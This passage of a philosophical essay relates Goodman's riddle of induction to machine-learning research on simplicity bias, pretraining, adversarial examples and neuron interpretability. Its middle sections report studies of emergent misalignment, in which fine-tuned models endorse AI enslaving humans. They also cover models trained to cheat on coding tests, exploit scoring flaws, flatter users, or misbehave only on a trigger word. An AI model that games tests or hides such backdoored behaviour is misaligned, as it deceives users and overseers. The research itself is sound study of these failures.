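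In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks of this kind among ordinary applications. They replaced the units' fixed response curve with one that an outer round of training could adjust to improve predictions on held-back examples. If ReLU suits a task, adjusting the curve should help little.

| Task | Result of adjusting the response curve |
|---|---|
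| Classifying images (four standard datasets) | Little gain; a search that starts from ReLU ends close to a smooth variant already in wide use |
| Predicting the class number of the same images as a quantity | Clear gain |
| Classifying rows in 16 tables of data | Networks catch up with decision trees, which often beat ReLU networks |
| Addition with remainders | Training reaches good predictions about ten times faster |

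The adjusted networks did better by learning more complex functions. When the researchers joined a handwritten digit and a photograph into one image, with both indicating the label, ReLU networks relied on the digit and did no better than chance at predicting the label from the photograph alone. Networks with a different activation function relied more on the photograph.

ReLU's near-optimal result on images also needs a qualification. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) varied the strength of this bias in CLIP, a larger model that connects images with text. A stronger bias went with better accuracy on images from new conditions, while a weaker one went with better resistance to small changes an attacker tailored to the model.

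Simplicity bias is arbitrary in one sense, because engineers can choose designs that lack it. But the choice differs from a convention such as which side of the road to drive on, where either side works if everyone agrees, because agreeing to use sine units would not make them good at classifying photographs.

### When more data changes the preferred rule

A network's preferred rule also depends on how many examples it has seen. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of using a rule *p* on *N* examples is

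*L*(*p*) + Σ −log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*)

where *L*(*p*) is the length of the rule's own description. The sum adds up the cost of encoding each label *y*, given its input *x*, with the help of the rule. The first term is fixed, while the second grows with *N*.

Suppose that a colour shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and a further 0.7 bits to encode each label, while a rule about shape takes 1,000 bits and a further 0.4 per label. The shortcut has the smaller total with 1,000 examples, at 800 bits to 1,400, but the shape rule has the smaller total with 10,000, at 5,000 bits to 7,100. The two totals are equal at (1,000 − 100)/(0.7 − 0.4) = 3,000 examples, where the preference changes from the shortcut to the shape rule.

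Marty and colleagues tested this idea on a version of the coloured digits with an additional cue, a watermark in the last column of pixels. The watermarks helped to predict the label, but using them meant memorising many arbitrary patterns that differed between environments. The theory implies two thresholds in the amount of training data. Below *N*ₘᵢₙ, a network relies on colour, the simple shortcut, because it has too little data to justify the added complexity of learning shapes. Between the thresholds, it relies mainly on shape. Above *N*ₘₐₓ, it has enough data to justify memorising the watermarks and becomes unreliable again in new environments. Collecting more data can therefore make a network either more or less reliable. Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

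These predictions need a value for *L*(*p*), which Marty and colleagues get by training networks on growing sets of examples and adding up how much worse the networks' early predictions are than their final ones. A rule therefore counts as simple if the network learns it quickly. They admit in a footnote that description length depends on the learner, because a learning algorithm can have arbitrary prior knowledge built into its basic operations. This doesn't weaken their predictions about when networks switch, but it means the theory can't show that a network's preferred rule is simple in any sense beyond being easy for that network to learn.

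As in Solomonoff's method, more data can't help decide whether emeralds are "green" or "grue" here, because the two predicates have the same loss per label before *t* and differ only in description length.

### The same stones in two encodings

The gemstone network shows where the preference for "green" comes from. Suppose engineers code colour as 1 for green and −1 for blue, and time as 1 for stones examined before *t* and −1 for the rest. Multiplication then replaces the exclusive-or, so grue = colour × time. They train the network only on stones examined before *t*, labelling the green ones 1 and the blue ones −1.

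*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) studied this kind of training, in which one input never varies until the test. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of inputs. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. The paper proposed that several common kinds of network tend towards the lowest-degree rule that fits the examples. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) proved this for three simplified kinds of network and found the same tendency in experiments with transformers, the design behind most language models. If the true rule is *x*₁*x*₂ but *x*₁ is always 1 in training, such a network learns *x*₂. The tendency is weaker in some designs and with very large training steps.

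"Green" has degree 1 in this encoding and "grue" has degree 2, so the network will tend to project "green". If the engineers supply grue and time as the inputs instead, the degrees swap, because green = grue × time, and the network will tend to project "grue".

The result does not depend on a bias towards low degree. For every stone in the training set, time is 1, so grue = colour × 1 = colour. The two encodings therefore give the network exactly the same numbers. If training starts from the same weights and takes the examples in the same order, it produces the same network, weight for weight. The encodings differ only for stones from after *t*:

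| New stone | Input as (colour, time) | Input as (grue, time) |
|---|---|---|
| Green | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Blue | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

The network gives the same output for a new green stone under one encoding as for a new blue stone under the other. So if it projects "green" when its inputs are colour and time, it must project "grue" when its inputs are grue and time. This holds for both ReLU and sine units and for any amount of data, so no choice of design could make the network favour "green" under both encodings.

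Even with a better measure of simplicity, which functions count as simple would still depend on how the inputs are encoded. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, note that researchers still lack a broadly applicable measure, and propose measuring how sharply a network's output bends along straight paths between pairs of examples. Their measure tracks generalisation well and does not depend on how the network's weights represent its function. But the encoding determines which inputs lie between two examples. On the straight path from an old green stone to a new one, the rule "green" is constant if the inputs are colour and time. If the inputs are grue and time, the same rule is expressed by the product of the two inputs, which falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1.

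### Whether selection answers the objection

Defenders of natural properties can reply that engineers did not choose these encodings and designs arbitrarily, but tried many and kept those that worked. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU units, residual connections and layer normalization became popular through such a collective search. The 2025 results support this view. Teney and colleagues observe that the designs are nearly optimal for images, which are largely what researchers tuned them on.

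Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* recalls a joke about people who expect the future not to resemble the past. When someone asks why they keep this belief when it has brought them only misery, they answer that it has never worked before. Engineers, unlike these people, drop encodings that fail, and any version of grue whose date has passed would have failed.

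The reply succeeds against the view that simplicity bias is a mere convention. But this kind of selection, like the natural selection Quine appealed to, can only act on past results. Before *t*, the two encodings of the gemstones produce the same network and the same test scores, so trial and error could not have favoured one over the other. And if engineers score a classifier for "wrong" against human verdicts, selection will favour designs that reproduce those verdicts.

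An experiment could show how much of a network's preference depends on a single choice of vocabulary, although no experiment before *t* can show that the colour encoding is the right one. Suppose the gemstone network has 21 inputs, such as colour, chromium content and the absorption of red light, that always agree in the training examples. Abbe and colleagues' result implies that a network with the low-degree tendency should spread its weight evenly over these inputs. If the engineers re-encode only the colour input in the style of grue, the other 20 will outweigh it after *t*, and the network will still project "green". They would have to re-encode at least 11 of the 21 to make it project "grue".

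Engineers could try this with real sensors and large networks by re-encoding more and more of the inputs and testing on cases where the two rules disagree. If re-encoding one input changed the network's rule, its preference would be largely an artefact of vocabulary, as Goodman's followers should expect. If the rule survived until most of the inputs had been re-encoded, the network would be following an agreement among many separate measurements, as Boyd's account of kinds would predict. In either case, re-encoding every input would still produce "grue", but on Norton's view the engineers might then only have put the same facts in another notation.

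## Whether training history decides what a network projects

If projectible predicates are the entrenched ones, as Goodman held, a network's pretraining should affect which of two equally supported rules it learns, even when its design and input encoding are held fixed. Researchers have tested this by taking networks with different pretraining, fine-tuning them on examples that fit both rules, and then giving them new cases on which the rules disagree.

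### Surface rules and grammatical rules

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, ran an early version of this test on the language model RoBERTa. They pretrained three copies from scratch on each of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and also used the published RoBERTa, which had seen about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned every model to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, sentences in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the second class had neither feature. A model could score perfectly by learning either the grammatical rule or the surface rule. The test sentences had one feature without the other. Pairing four grammatical features with five surface features, such as sentence length and title-style capitals, gave twenty such tasks.

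The models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only the 30-billion-word model followed the grammatical rule with any consistency, and even it often followed the surface rule. Smaller differences in pretraining had a visible effect when Warstadt and colleagues replaced a few ambiguous examples with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule. The 1-billion-word models switched to the grammatical rule when these made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the examples. The 10- and 100-million-word models switched at between 0.3% and 1%, and the 1-million-word models never fully switched.

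The models could detect most of the grammatical features long before they preferred them. When only a grammatical rule fitted the labels, even models with little pretraining usually learned it. In Goodman's terms, a model that can find the main verb yet sorts sentences by the word "the" has the grammatical predicate but does not project it.

This is suggestive evidence for Goodman, but the models differed in more than the amount of text. Warstadt and colleagues allowed smaller networks for smaller amounts of text, and the 30-billion-word model came from another group, which used a different mixture of sources. The amount of text is also only a rough guide to how often a model has relied on a particular feature.

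### How often a rule wins

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, came closer to counting uses. They trained a small language model and tested whether it had learned to use "she" after a girl's name, as in "Sue cried because she", rather than "he", the more common pronoun overall. The rule survived in all nine runs on a collection of simple stories, where "she" often follows a girl's name, but in none of the runs on web text, where this happens much less often. In one web run, the model reached 94% accuracy early in training and later fell to nearly zero, although the sentences that supported the rule were still in the data. The tendency to write "he" had displaced the rule, much as a better entrenched hypothesis overrides a rival in Goodman's theory.

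Li and Sreedhar also edited the text directly, changing "an" to "a" before vowels in a growing share of cases. As the share grew, the model's final accuracy fell from 96% to 67%, 49%, 29%, 13% and finally 0%. This is only an indirect test of entrenchment, because every changed word is also a counterexample, and Goodman discards violated hypotheses before he compares how entrenched the others are. The opposite edit is harder for him to explain. Li and Sreedhar added support for the "she" rule to the web text, at up to three times its density in the stories. A simple count of past uses would predict that the model recovers the rule, but no run did so in a way that passed their controls.

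A better predictor may be how easily a network can extract a feature, for example by taking a weighted sum of its internal activity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes an earlier finding by Hermann and Lampinen about image features that predict the label equally well. Given two such features, networks usually come to represent the one that was easier to read out this way before training. A network can therefore be biased toward some features before it has any training history. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar bias in language models trained by reward. It measures extractability by the number of bits needed to encode a feature's labels using a small probe trained to read the feature from the model.

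Pretraining can change what is easy to extract. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) taught language models new relations based on ones they had learned in pretraining. In all 11 models, the new relations generalised better if a linear readout could recover the old answers before fine-tuning. Recall of the old answers mattered too, but mostly because well-recalled relations also tended to be linearly readable. The fine-tuned models' errors followed the readout more closely than they followed recall.

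These results suggest that training history affects what a network projects through the state it leaves the network in, rather than through the record itself. They also link entrenchment to simplicity, because Marty and colleagues count a rule as simple if a network learns it quickly, and pretraining can make a rule quicker to learn. For a pretrained network, the entrenched rule and the simple rule may often be the same.

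### From insecure code to bad advice

A well-known discovery about fine-tuning raises the same question for an evaluative predicate. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they call *emergent misalignment*, which they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. Some answers called for AI to enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or recommended crimes. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful answers was about 50%.

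The training examples fitted at least two descriptions of what the assistant was supposed to do: write insecure code, or behave badly. Betley and colleagues tested whether the code alone caused the broad misalignment by fine-tuning another model on the same code, but in examples where the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. That model did not become broadly misaligned in the same way, so they suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters.

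This contrast may not hold for every model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on both sets of data. The insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of the original order.

The bad behaviour also spreads unevenly. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful answers in one subject (medicine, finance or sport) and one kind of task (giving advice, tutoring, criticising or summarising). The bad behaviour spread more readily to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks. If the models were projecting a predicate, it was often closer to "bad advice" than to "bad".

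### General and narrow solutions

Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why a model doesn't learn to behave badly only in the field it was fine-tuned on. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo's team compared this narrow solution with the general one on measures of efficiency and stability, and found the general solution much easier to reach. Zhang and colleagues then looked for a less harmful solution by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice with different schedules for the size of each weight change. No run produced a model that fitted the training examples equally well and behaved meaningfully better on other questions. Their search varied only this schedule, so it does not show that ordinary training could never find a narrow solution.

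Narrow solutions do exist if engineers penalise the alternatives. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied a different kind of narrowness, in which a model behaves badly only under the system prompt used in training. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. They fine-tuned models to cheat on programming tasks, by writing code that passed the visible tests and failed hidden ones, under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". In one version, they minimised

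*L* + average of *D*(*f*₀ ‖ *f*)

where *L* is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, *f*₀ gives the original model's probabilities for possible answers when there is no system prompt, and *f* gives the current model's. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two are identical and grows as they move apart. The model could therefore learn to cheat under the training prompt without penalty, as long as its behaviour with no prompt stayed the same.

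| Model | Penalty | Cheating under the training prompt | Cheating under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 86.7% | 24.5% |

The penalised models learned to cheat about as well as the others, so they were able to learn the narrow rule. Without the penalty, training led to the broad rule. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehave only when a certain word appears. Engineers can train models to follow rules that change with the date, so networks can project grue-like predicates.

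Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of history by first fine-tuning some models, with no system prompt, to mention goblins in their answers. They then trained these models under various other prompts on conversations in which the assistant praised the user, and measured how often the models agreed with users' incorrect solutions. Without the goblin training, this agreement was 20.7 percentage points more common under the training prompt than under other prompts. With it, the gap was only 7.4 points. The later training was the same, so the earlier training must have broadened the later training's effect. The earlier training seems to have changed how much the model's behaviour under one prompt affected its behaviour under others, rather than to have entrenched "flattering", since goblins have nothing to do with flattery.

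### Whether the models project "bad"

A follower of Goodman could explain emergent misalignment as follows. A model's pretraining text describes bad people doing many kinds of bad things far more often than it describes otherwise decent people who write insecure code. The fine-tuning examples fit both "insecure code" and "what a bad person would do", and the model projects the second because it is much better entrenched.

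Some evidence suggests that the models use a general structure that predates the fine-tuning. Nadaf had the Qwen model read identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The resulting difference in the model's internal activity was similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing this pattern throughout a harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the original pattern to a model without the harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, removing the pattern also eliminated the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment did not turn a general solution into a narrow one. Nadaf also extracted the pattern from a model already trained as an assistant, so it may not have come from pretraining.

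Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of similar features. The documents that activated them most strongly often told stories about villains and domination, which fits the Goodmanian explanation. But fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, while fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Frequent descriptions of villains are therefore not enough to make a model act like one. Perhaps models learn how stories continue from the stories and how an assistant behaves from the harmful answers.

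Work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic provides better evidence for the role of training history. They found that models which learned to exploit flaws in their scoring also became broadly misaligned. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that this broad misalignment disappeared when the team used documents in the style of pretraining text to break the conceptual link between such exploits and bad behaviour. This is very close to what Goodman would predict, because the model no longer classified the exploits as instances of bad behaviour.

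There are several rival explanations of emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this, since fine-tuning on even the highest-rated answers from a chemistry forum caused some broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated answers caused more. But erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained and so had no safety training to lose. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model's representation of characters breaks down. It cites evidence that a model instructed to play an evil character gives a different pattern of harmful answers than a fine-tuned model does, which would be surprising if fine-tuning simply switched on a general evil character.

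Alternatively, the spread may have little to do with badness. Askin and colleagues built an artificial world in which each task had two acceptable answers, such as the first or the last item in a sequence. They trained a small model to give one kind of answer everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give the other kind for a single task in a single domain. The second kind spread to other domains, although neither was better than the other. So a broad change can occur without any evaluative concept, as long as the model uses the same mechanism to make that choice in many settings.

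The evidence supports the claim that something general, produced at least partly by earlier training, mediates the change. The experiments do not establish that it is the predicate "bad", since they have not separated badness in general from recklessness, hostility to the user or departure from the assistant's usual role.

### History, design and chance

The cleanest way to study the effect of training history is to vary the pretraining and keep the network's design the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion weights, which had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in scenarios about AI. A model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the text, reduced this to 9%, while adding documents about misbehaving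 ones raised it to 51%. After identical further training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the first two models chose the misaligned action 34% and 9% of the time. But the model pretrained with documents about misbehaving AI ended up less misaligned than the one pretrained on ordinary text, so its history clearly mattered, but in the opposite direction from what a count of examples would suggest.

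Training history can also matter more for some tasks than for others. In the artificial world, Askin and colleagues raised the share of the second answer in the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100%. The spread to other domains stayed between 15% and 18% for the easiest task but rose from about 7% to 15% for the hardest.

A network's design also affects what it projects, as the experiments on simplicity bias showed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on numbers of 40 digits. Single-layer networks failed the test however wide they were, despite adding shorter numbers perfectly. They had learned something like Kripke's "quus", which agrees with addition only for numbers up to a certain size. Some three-layer networks passed and others failed, though they differed only in the random seed,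 which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples.

The seed is therefore a third cause, and it can have a large effect. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 copies of one network on the same statements about the geometry of cities. They then taught each copy a new task, using groups of cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on mixed groups. The copies had nearly equal errors after pretraining, but their accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%. A good result depended on the combination of starting weights and data order, and neither alone was enough to predict it. Training two poor copies to match a good copy's internal activity raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%, but training them to match its outputs did not help. Goodman's theory has no obvious way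 to account for the differences between copies, because they all had the same record apart from its order.

To apportion the three causes, researchers would have to cross them. They could take several designs and pretrain each on several bodies of data that differ only in how often each of two predicates helps with prediction, using dozens of seeds for every combination. They would then fine-tune all the networks on the same ambiguous examples and record which predicate each one projects. Suppose that the share of runs projecting predicate *A* came out like this:

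| | History favours *A* | History favours *B* |
|---|---|---|
| First design | 90% | 30% |
| Second design | 70% | 10% |

History would then make a difference of 60 percentage points in both designs, and design would make a difference of 20 points under both histories. Variation within each combination of design and history would be due to chance. But if the second design gave 50% under both histories, history would matter only in the first design, and no single figure could express history's share. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such interactions between history and design. In the simple networks it analyses, the relative size of the starting weights in different layers determines whether the network can both reuse what it learned in pretraining and refine it further.

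Computing time is an obstacle, since each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 processor hours, but small networks would be enough for a first attempt. To test Goodman's account, one of the two predicates should be gerrymandered. If heavy use in pretraining led networks of every design to project it as readily as an ordinary predicate with the same record, entrenchment would explain most of what they project. If the networks still favored the ordinary predicate, something other than its record would have to explain the preference.

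## Whether a predictively useful feature must be a real one

Anyone who thinks that natural properties make predicates projectible needs a way to find those properties, and the obvious evidence is successful prediction. If a feature keeps giving the right label for new images, it seems to reflect some real likeness among the things in them. Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, are a good test of this idea. In one case, researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph by amounts too small for people to notice, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. A 2019 experiment suggested that the patterns responsible for such mistakes are often good predictors, although many researchers had assumed they were random noise that networks had fitted in their training data.

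### Training on images that look mislabelled

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) treats a feature as a function *f* that gives each image *x* a number. For labels *y* of 1 or −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is *robust* if that average stays above zero even after an adversary changes every image, within a small limit, to lower the average as much as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is *non-robust*. The shape of an animal's ears is probably robust, but a faint pattern across thousands of pixels may not be.

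To find out how much non-robust features can predict by themselves, they took each training image, chose a target class, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the image with that class, so a picture that still looked like a cat to people might be labelled "deer". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

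| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with target classes chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same target for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs, so guessing would score 10%. The alterations might add traces of robust features of the target class, and Gabriel Goh found that these traces could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. They are a less plausible explanation for the last row, where all the cats might be labeled "deer". A network that learned the visible shapes would then call ordinary cats deer and do worse than chance.

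Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others with different designs. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the networks learning similar non-robust features from the same kind of data. In support, they trained five designs on the altered images with fixed targets. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images. On their view, ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature, and only people regard one feature as the right basis for the label.

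### How well the claim has held up

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the basic result but showed that some adversarial examples do not depend on predictive features. They classed an alteration as an "adversarial bug", a blind spot of one network, if it fooled that network but did not change the output of four others that differed only in their random seeds. Bugs were common among very small alterations, whereas larger ones mostly exploited features of the data. Bugs were also less robust to small random rotations, crops and colour changes. After these changes, about 86% of the examples designed not to transfer to other networks regained their correct labels, while 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong ones.

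Non-robust features may be useful only under familiar conditions. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2019 design on five sets of medical images. Networks trained only on non-robust features scored 59% on tissue slides, where guessing would score 11%, and 82% on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing would score 50%. The paper also compared ordinary networks with *adversarially trained* ones, which had to give stable answers when an adversary altered the images. On tissue slides, the ordinary network scored 88.6% and the adversarially trained one 76.1%. When blur, noise and similar changes degraded the slides, their scores fell to 24.9% and 45.8%, respectively. The pattern was similar on most of the other sets, though the changes were artificial and might not match those seen in hospitals.

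Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) posed a more fundamental challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, arguing that a truly useful feature should help a network however it learns. Besides training with labels, they tried three methods that need none: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They scored robust and non-robust features separately, dividing networks' performance with only those features by their performance with whole images, and took the lowest result across the four methods. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust ones 0.307, though the two had looked about equally useful when networks were trained only with labels. Adversarial examples also transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

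*Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features are now commonly seen as spurious shortcuts. That seems broadly right for the tissue slides, where these features predict well until conditions change. But the 2019 result refutes the idea that the networks had merely memorised noise, though it leaves open what the features correspond to.

### Signal, noise and artifacts

Cameron Buckner argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that these results reopen Goodman's riddle. Quine's appeal to evolution gives people some reason to trust the similarities they notice, but it does not show that predicates people cannot perceive are unfit for projection. A network might find a better set of predicates. Buckner speculates that networks predict protein folding so well because they detect complex patterns, spread across the whole molecule, that human scientists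 cannot grasp.

The comparison with Goodman holds in one respect. "Looks like a cat" and "has the cat pattern in its pixels" agree on nearly all ordinary photographs but differ on altered ones, much as "green" and "grue" differ after *t*. Success on ordinary photographs therefore does not determine how to label altered ones. But engineers can make altered images today and see what each predicate implies about them, whereas nobody can examine an emerald from after *t* before then.

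Buckner thinks the debate has wrongly assumed that a pattern must be either signal or noise. He adds a third category, *artifacts*, which predict well but come partly from the instrument or the method of analysis. A lens flare tells a viewer where the light source is, but its shape and colour depend on the lens as well as the light. Buckner also recalls a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably set off a visual migraine when he cycled past. The jagged shape in his vision was not part of the forest, but it was an excellent sign that he was there.

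His mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding sine waves together. If the signal jumps from −1 to 1, the sum rises to about 1.18 just after the jump, then settles near 1. Adding more waves makes this overshoot narrower and moves it closer to the jump, but its height stays nearly the same. The overshoot is therefore a reliable guide to where the signal jumps but a misleading one to the signal's value there.

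### Three tests for artifacts

Buckner proposes three ways to tell artifacts from real features. The first is to trace a feature's cause. Engineers did this with the checkerboard patterns that often appeared in images made by early generative networks. They traced the patterns to the way the networks enlarged images, and changed that step to reduce them.

Researchers have since investigated whether adversarial examples are caused by *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120° apart, but increasing one by 1 then lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5 each. An attacker can exploit this interference. Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that changing the amount of superposition in small networks changed their robustness,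 and that adversarial training reduced superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient for this vulnerability but not necessary. It also argues that correlations in the data influence how networks arrange features, which would explain why attacks transfer between networks.

These findings do not mean that non-robust features are artifacts of packing. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines the two accounts. Adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to pack. In an artificial dataset with known non-robust features, the network dropped exactly those.

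Buckner's second test is *triangulation*, which he takes from sociology. If several different methods find the same feature, it is less likely to be an artifact of any one of them. The 2023 comparison of training methods was in effect such a test, and non-robust features did badly on it. But as Buckner points out, triangulation depends on knowing which differences between methods matter. If Li and colleagues had varied only the network's design, the features would have passed. A real feature can also fail the test. Many birds have a kind of colour receptor that most people lack, so they can see markings on plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Comparing several human observers would wrongly suggest that those markings aren't real.

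The third test is intervention. Taking migraine medicine would have removed the shape from Buckner's vision and changed nothing in the forest. If biochemists could use a pattern that a network found to make a protein fold in a chosen way, they would have strong evidence that the pattern is real. Buckner grants that this test may be too strict for some real features. For instance, blowing smoke away does not put out a fire, but smoke is a real feature of the scene and a good sign of fire.

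Editing a photograph of a cat, whether by altering pixels or painting over the ears, does not change the cat. Such edits show which features a network uses, but not whether those features belong to the animal. To test a predictive pattern in the tissue slides, pathologists could scan the same slide on two machines. If the pattern changed with the scanner and not with the tissue, they would have good reason to call it an artifact.

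Investigators might still want to use a predictive feature that is an artifact. Buckner admits that what counts as an artifact depends on the investigator's purpose. For example, J. J. Abrams deliberately added lens flares to a *Star Trek* film, in which one fan counted 721. He wanted the audience to see them, but a viewer who mistook one for a weapon firing would have been wrong.

This admission weakens the hope that prediction reveals natural properties, but it does not mean that preference decides which features are real. A flare is a real property of the photograph, and "has a flare here" is projectible across pictures taken with the same lens. Someone makes an error only if they attribute the flare to the scene. "Green" is similar, because which surfaces look green depends on human eyes as well as on the surfaces. Predictive success is evidence that *something* reliably connects a feature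 with a label. Boyd's followers can accept this, since they already look for the mechanism behind a prediction. Buckner's first and third tests are ways to find that mechanism.

### Neurons or directions

All these tests require engineers to identify which features a network uses. Inside a network, an input becomes a list of numbers, one for the activity of each unit, or neuron. Researchers can treat each neuron as a predicate, or each *direction*, meaning a weighted sum of many neurons' activity.

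The state of two neurons with activities *a* and *b* can also be described by the sum *s* = *a* + *b* and the difference *d* = *a* − *b*. Each pair can be defined in terms of the other, as "green" and "grue" can, since *a* = (*s* + *d*)/2 and *b* = (*s* − *d*)/2. But the network's operations can treat the two descriptions differently. ReLU, for example, sets negative values to zero for each neuron separately, so each neuron's new value depends only on its old one. If *a* is 3 and *b* is −1, they become 3 and 0, while *s* goes from 2 to 3 and *d* from 4 to 3. Calculating the new value of either *s* or *d* requires the old values of both. Neurons are therefore a privileged description of this step, regardless of human vocabulary.

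Researchers nevertheless moved away from studying individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually attributed this to superposition and trained a second network to extract meaningful directions.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting positive and negative activity separately. Many neurons that seem to mix jobs came to detect more things as training went on. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

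Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view at Anthropic by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect on the output shows what these have in common, since it promotes the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be explained with as few neurons as extracted features.

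Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added. Two other directions each produced one behaviour when added alone, but an unrelated third behaviour when added together. Hewitt expects some to reply that these directions are not natural, and asks them to define "natural" in a way that avoids the counterexamples.

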